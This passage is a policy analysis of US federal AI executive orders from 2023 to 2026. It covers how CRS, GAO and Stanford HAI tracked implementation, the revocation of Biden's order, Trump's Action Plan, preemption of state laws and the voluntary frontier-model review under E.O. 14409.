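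Stuessy raises a similar doubt about privacy impact assessments, which agencies must carry out when they acquire or build systems that hold identifiable information. Officials may disagree about when a change to an existing system, such as adding AI to an old database, creates enough new risk to require another assessment. The order called for public comment on revising the rules, but CRS publications differ on who had to collect it. Stuessy names the director of the White House science office and the President's economic policy assistant, while R47843 identifies OMB as the lead agency.

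IN12308 also covers techniques that let agencies analyse data without exposing the people in it. These matter because someone can identify people by combining several apparently anonymous datasets. Stuessy notes that cost and a loss of accuracy may discourage agencies from adopting the techniques. Unlike the other two Insights, hers has no closing passage on what Congress might do.

### Who checked the work

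R47843 is a good guide to what Biden ordered and when it was due. Its tables remained of some use after the order was revoked, because a 2026 order, E.O. 14409, contains some similar tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes this overlap. But R47843 has no section of options for Congress and no column showing whether tasks were completed. It also seldom identifies the law behind a duty, though a few notes do, such as the one linking the AI use case inventory to the Advancing American AI Act. If every row had identified the underlying law, members of Congress could have seen at once which duties would outlast the order.

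On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that agencies had finished every action due in the first 90 days, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, checked that claim against public evidence and counted a task as implemented only if it found proof other than the White House's own fact sheet.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of the 21 requirements due by then, listed eight as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence to support the White House's claim about the other two. It listed the reports from model developers as in progress because Commerce had not disclosed what companies had reported.

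R47843 has one row for making visas easier for AI experts to obtain. Stanford, whose finer count lists 150 requirements, split this task in two and found that a State Department pilot had satisfied only one half. A committee working from the CRS table might have concluded that the pilot completed the task.

By the 180-day mark, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that the White House described as complete, or 71%, up from 52%. These figures measure openness as much as performance, because an unconfirmed task may still have been done. The researchers accepted that some secrecy was reasonable, for example about weaknesses that agencies had found in critical infrastructure. They also considered the reporting much better than it had been under earlier AI orders.

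GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined only 13 requirements, all due by the end of March 2024, and found that agencies had fully implemented them. GAO had chosen requirements with clear expectations, and they concerned management and hiring, which agencies largely control themselves. The result is weak evidence of how agencies performed on harder tasks, such as supervising model developers or setting standards for AI-generated content.

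Independent checks on the order's implementation became less frequent just as many of the larger products came due. Stanford HAI last updated the status of its tracker on June 18, 2024, and closed it after the revocation. Its *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), published three days before Trump took office, covered only a few requirements, such as appointing chief AI officers. The White House issued fact sheets in July and October 2024, but these were the administration's own accounts of its work.

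CRS has recorded some of the order's later results in its work on other subjects. In a brief on health policy, the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that on January 10, 2025, the health department published the AI strategic plan that the order required. Trump revoked the order ten days later.

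## Revocation and replacement: the orders and Action Plan of 2025

On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed E.O. 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including the 2023 AI order (item (ggg)). Three days later he signed E.O. 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which set a new policy and called for an action plan to carry it out.

### What ended and what remained

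The revocation immediately ended the 2023 order's unfinished tasks and its reporting requirement for model developers. E.O. 14179 dealt separately with the guidance and policies that agencies had already issued.

The health policy analyst Nora Wells describes the review of actions taken under the 2023 order in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025), In Focus IF13135. Officials had to check all of these actions against a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with that policy, or propose doing so, where this was "consistent with applicable law". An agency therefore could not use the review to drop a duty that Congress had imposed. The option to propose a change matters for formal rules, which an agency usually cannot withdraw without public notice and comment.

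The AI use case inventory and OMB's duty to guide agencies on AI remained in force because they were required by statute. In its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, OMB told agencies to speed up adoption but kept risk management practices and prioritized AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

Some programmes had a weaker legal basis. The National Science Foundation's pilot of a shared AI research resource drew on the revoked order and the work of a task force that Congress had created. According to Congressional Research Service Report R48555, a bill introduced in 2025, H.R. 2385, would give the resource its own statute. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023 to develop tests for AI risks, had no statutory basis because a 2024 bill to codify it had not passed. After the change of administration, its parent agency reportedly removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the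 skills listed in its agreements with the institute's scientific partners.

In the February 12 update of its product list, Insight IN12458, about three weeks after the revocation, CRS grouped its report and three Insights on the 2023 order under a heading that marked the order as rescinded. It added a note that the original versions predated E.O. 14179 and did not necessarily address it. CRS kept the four products available, which was sensible, since members still needed to know what agencies had been working on. But the note was in the list, so a member who went straight to the April 2024 text of R47843 would have found a table of deadlines and no sign that they had lapsed.

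### From safety to security

Laurie Harris's June 2025 report, R48555, is the fullest Congressional Research Service (CRS) account of the change in policy. CRS observes that successive administrations have rescinded or modified their predecessors' AI orders, so agencies may start work that the next administration does not continue. Five months after the revocation, it was still unclear how much of the work under the 2023 order would serve the new administration's aims.

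CRS also describes an apparent shift in emphasis from AI safety to AI security. In CRS's later usage, safety includes making AI act in line with human values, while security means protecting AI from threats such as cyberattack. Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work.

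The two administrations' policies overlapped on safety and security. Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report how they protected their models from theft, which is a security measure, and Trump's Office of Management and Budget still asked agencies for safe AI. The policies differed more clearly in what the second Trump administration left out, particularly the work on bias and civil rights, which had its own policy area in the 2023 order.

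For Congress, R48555 describes three broad approaches, which members could combine:

- rely on the powers agencies already have
- support voluntary standards and commitments by industry
- create new legal requirements

Federal agencies can use existing law against some harmful uses of AI. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly on its customers, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using it. CRS notes that relying on existing law adds no new burden on developers, but that states have been passing their own laws in the absence of federal ones. This approach also depends on who runs the agencies, because a new administration can enforce the same statute much less vigorously without revoking anything.

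Congress does not know exactly what authority agencies already have over AI. OMB asked agencies in 2020 to list it, but CRS found that few appeared to have published comprehensive answers. CRS suggests that Congress could ask the agencies directly or have GAO assess their authority.

Possible new requirements include impact assessments, outside audits, labels on AI-generated content and licences for advanced models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023. Critics replied that licences could benefit companies like his by keeping start-ups and open-source developers out of the market.

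Supporters of broad federal regulation argue that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty for developers and increase public trust in AI. They also want protection against discrimination and clear liability when AI causes harm. Opponents reply that existing law can deal with most risks, and that new rules would burden small companies most and slow the United States in its competition with China. They add that rules could discourage the experiments that make AI safer. A third group of analysts does not see regulation and innovation as alternatives and prefers rules for particular uses.

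Both main camps say their approach would help innovation, so much of the dispute is about whether uncertainty or compliance costs companies more. The evidence from Europe is weak so far. Meta and Apple reportedly held back some AI products there, but they blamed European regulation generally, including competition and data protection rules, and most of the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect. Some analysts expect the act to help European developers by giving them one set of rules across 27 countries.

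### The Action Plan and its three orders

In February 2025 the National Science Foundation invited the public to suggest policies for the plan that E.O. 14179 required. In its notice, the agency claimed that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", which IF13135 quotes without assessing. Because the order mostly assigned tasks to agencies, the claim is more plausible as a prediction of the rules they might have written later than as a description of the order.

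The public sent more than 10,000 comments, according to a White House article cited in the House Science Committee's (2026) charter for a hearing on the plan. Many of the comments CRS describes supported the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

R48555 gives the plan's deadline as July 30, apparently counting 180 days from the order's publication in the Federal Register. The deadline would be July 22 if counted from the day Trump signed the order. The White House released the plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23. It has sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

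Wells examines what the plan means for health care. The plan attributes the slow adoption of AI there to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, and calls for a "try-first" culture. It also recommends that the Food and Drug Administration help create "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision while exempt from certain rules. An agency can waive only the requirements that its statutes allow it to waive. R48555 had listed new authority for sandboxes among the options for Congress.

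Trump signed three orders alongside the plan. The first, E.O. 14318, aims to speed up federal permits for AI data centres and their energy infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), Report R48762, covers the same subject in detail. It cites an Energy Department study projecting that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from about 4.4% in 2023.

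R48762 suggests that faster federal permitting would help some projects much more than others. State and local authorities usually decide where a data centre can go, and no single federal permit covers its energy supply. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence, while states issue many of the permits required under federal pollution laws. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025, but its environmental agency listed only 184 air permits of the main type for new sources, most of them for diesel backup generators.

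The Congressional Research Service gives Congress three choices: reform permitting for all infrastructure, change the law for data centres alone, or leave the law as it is and monitor developments. One bill in the second category, H.R. 5927, would amend the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require reports on AI models. R48762 does not cover environmental reviews, coordination between agencies or how long permits take. Members would need that information to judge whether the order was saving time, as intended.

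The second order, E.O. 14319, requires the large language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that companies whose models violate the principles could put their federal contracts at risk.

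A President has stronger legal authority over what agencies buy than over what companies build, though the government is a large customer and its purchases can influence what companies build. A later President could drop the principles as easily as they were adopted. H.R. 5315 would prevent that by writing similar principles into statute, but the bill tracker CongressDocket shows no CRS summary of the bill.

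The third order, E.O. 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish a programme promoting complete packages of American AI technology abroad. That period ended on October 21, 2025. A week later, the department's International Trade Administration (2025) asked for public comment on the programme's work in a notice.

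CRS gave the 2023 order its own reference table but seems to have covered the 2025 orders mainly in publications on the subjects they address. No title in its November 2026 catalogue mentions E.O. 14319, 14320, 14363 or 14365, though CRS may have published something on them elsewhere. IF13135, a brief on health care, summarises the three July orders, including the one on AI exports.

That brief also covers E.O. 14355, a September 2025 order on using AI against childhood cancer. It also describes the health department's new AI strategy, which was issued on December 4, less than eleven months after the plan that Biden's order had required. No comprehensive federal standards exist for AI in health care, and Wells's main question for Congress is who should take part in deciding on safeguards.

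### The Genesis Mission and its money

E.O. 14363, which Trump signed on November 24, 2025, launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the Energy Department to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee lists the requirements, which include identifying useful data, coordinating research funding or prize competitions across agencies, and working with outside partners.

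According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the mission's funding has come from the Energy Department's regular appropriations. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. In his fiscal 2027 budget, Trump did not request money for the mission by name, but he requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support it.

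At a House hearing on the mission, Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the Energy Subcommittee, welcomed the idea but said that funding cuts would affect it. According to the American Institute of Physics, she complained that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and ended billions of dollars in grants. Congress, rather than the order, will largely determine how big the mission becomes.

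### An order against state AI laws

All 50 states considered AI legislation in 2025, and 38 enacted some. R48555 reports the common criticism that differing state laws raise costs for companies that operate across the country, especially small ones with few lawyers. One remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation, but the Senate struck it from a large budget bill on July 1, 2025, a decision that Hung (2026) calls a clear rejection.

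Trump then issued E.O. 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order criticises Colorado by name for a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination.

The order cannot itself preempt those laws. Preemption normally requires a statute or an agency rule authorized by one, and E.O. 14365 opens by citing only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. The Senate's vote makes it harder to argue that Congress quietly approved, though it did not forbid the President to act, because a vote in one chamber is not a law.

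The administration therefore has to work through other institutions. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, for instance by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray expects the legal theories behind such suits to face significant obstacles. The order also uses federal funding to pressure states, and this could draw the same legal objection as Trump's 2017 order on sanctuary cities.

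The Justice Department, which created its task force on January 9, 2026, was the only department to meet the order's deadlines, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free markets. On March 20, the White House released the legislative framework that the order called for, as the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reported. By June, members of Congress had produced another preemption bill. States can still enforce their laws unless a court blocks them or Congress passes such a bill.

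The order may still discourage states from legislating. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts who advised state legislators in January 2026 concluded that the order created administrative obstacles but would probably be litigated. R48555 could not assess the order because it came out six months earlier. The CRS catalogue now includes a report on the law of algorithmic discrimination, the subject of the Colorado law.

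### Congress questions the White House

The House Science Committee held a hearing on the Action Plan on January 14, 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a subcommittee how the administration was carrying out the plan and where it needed Congress to act, according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*. A Senate subcommittee had held its own hearing in September 2025, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

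CRS regularly offers hearings like these as an option for oversight. These hearings gave members a public account from the official responsible for much of the plan. But that account came from the administration, and members could not hold agencies to the plan as they could to a statutory deadline.

### A voluntary review of frontier models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed E.O. 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. This time CRS published a brief on the order itself, In Focus IF13268, dated July 9. It is the only product in the November catalogue with an AI order in its title. Its lead author, Chris Jaikaran, had also co-written the report on the 2023 order.

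The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists nine tasks, compared with 111 rows for the 2023 order. Five were due by July 2 and three by August 1. The ninth, prosecuting cybercrime committed with AI, has no deadline. The short timetable avoids one weakness of Biden's order, whose longest chain of deadlines ran past the end of his term. CRS published the brief a week after the first deadlines but did not say whether agencies had met them.

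CRS does not identify which of the tasks resemble those in the 2023 order. The two orders are most clearly alike on cybersecurity, though Trump's goes beyond the Pentagon trial that Biden ordered. It expands the use of AI to defend government networks and calls for grants to fund research on detecting software weaknesses.

The two orders differ most in how they treat model developers. Biden required reports from companies that trained models above a compute threshold. Trump asks companies to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies are to decide which models qualify by testing the models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. The benchmark measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and access to a model can reveal more than a company's report on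 it, but companies can refuse to give access.

CRS sees gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order left agencies to define "covered frontier model" by August 1. It also relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury, which must lead the new clearinghouse on AI-related vulnerabilities, had not specifically requested money for it. Gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could also attract attackers.

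IF13268 raises the question of whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. Earlier agreements suggest some limits of the voluntary approach. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every leading company or make the results public.

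On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, and the department lifted the restriction on June 30. CRS suggests that members consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary framework. A developer might submit a model for review to avoid a sudden restriction, or withhold it for fear that the review would lead to one.

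On July 31, CRS published a paper on the government's disputes with Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, CRS described E.O. 14409 as the main basis of federal oversight of frontier AI. By then, courts had issued conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's restrictions. CRS suggested that Congress could investigate the Pentagon's use of its authority, legislate on sensitive uses of AI such as surveillance, or wait for the courts to decide what existing law allows.
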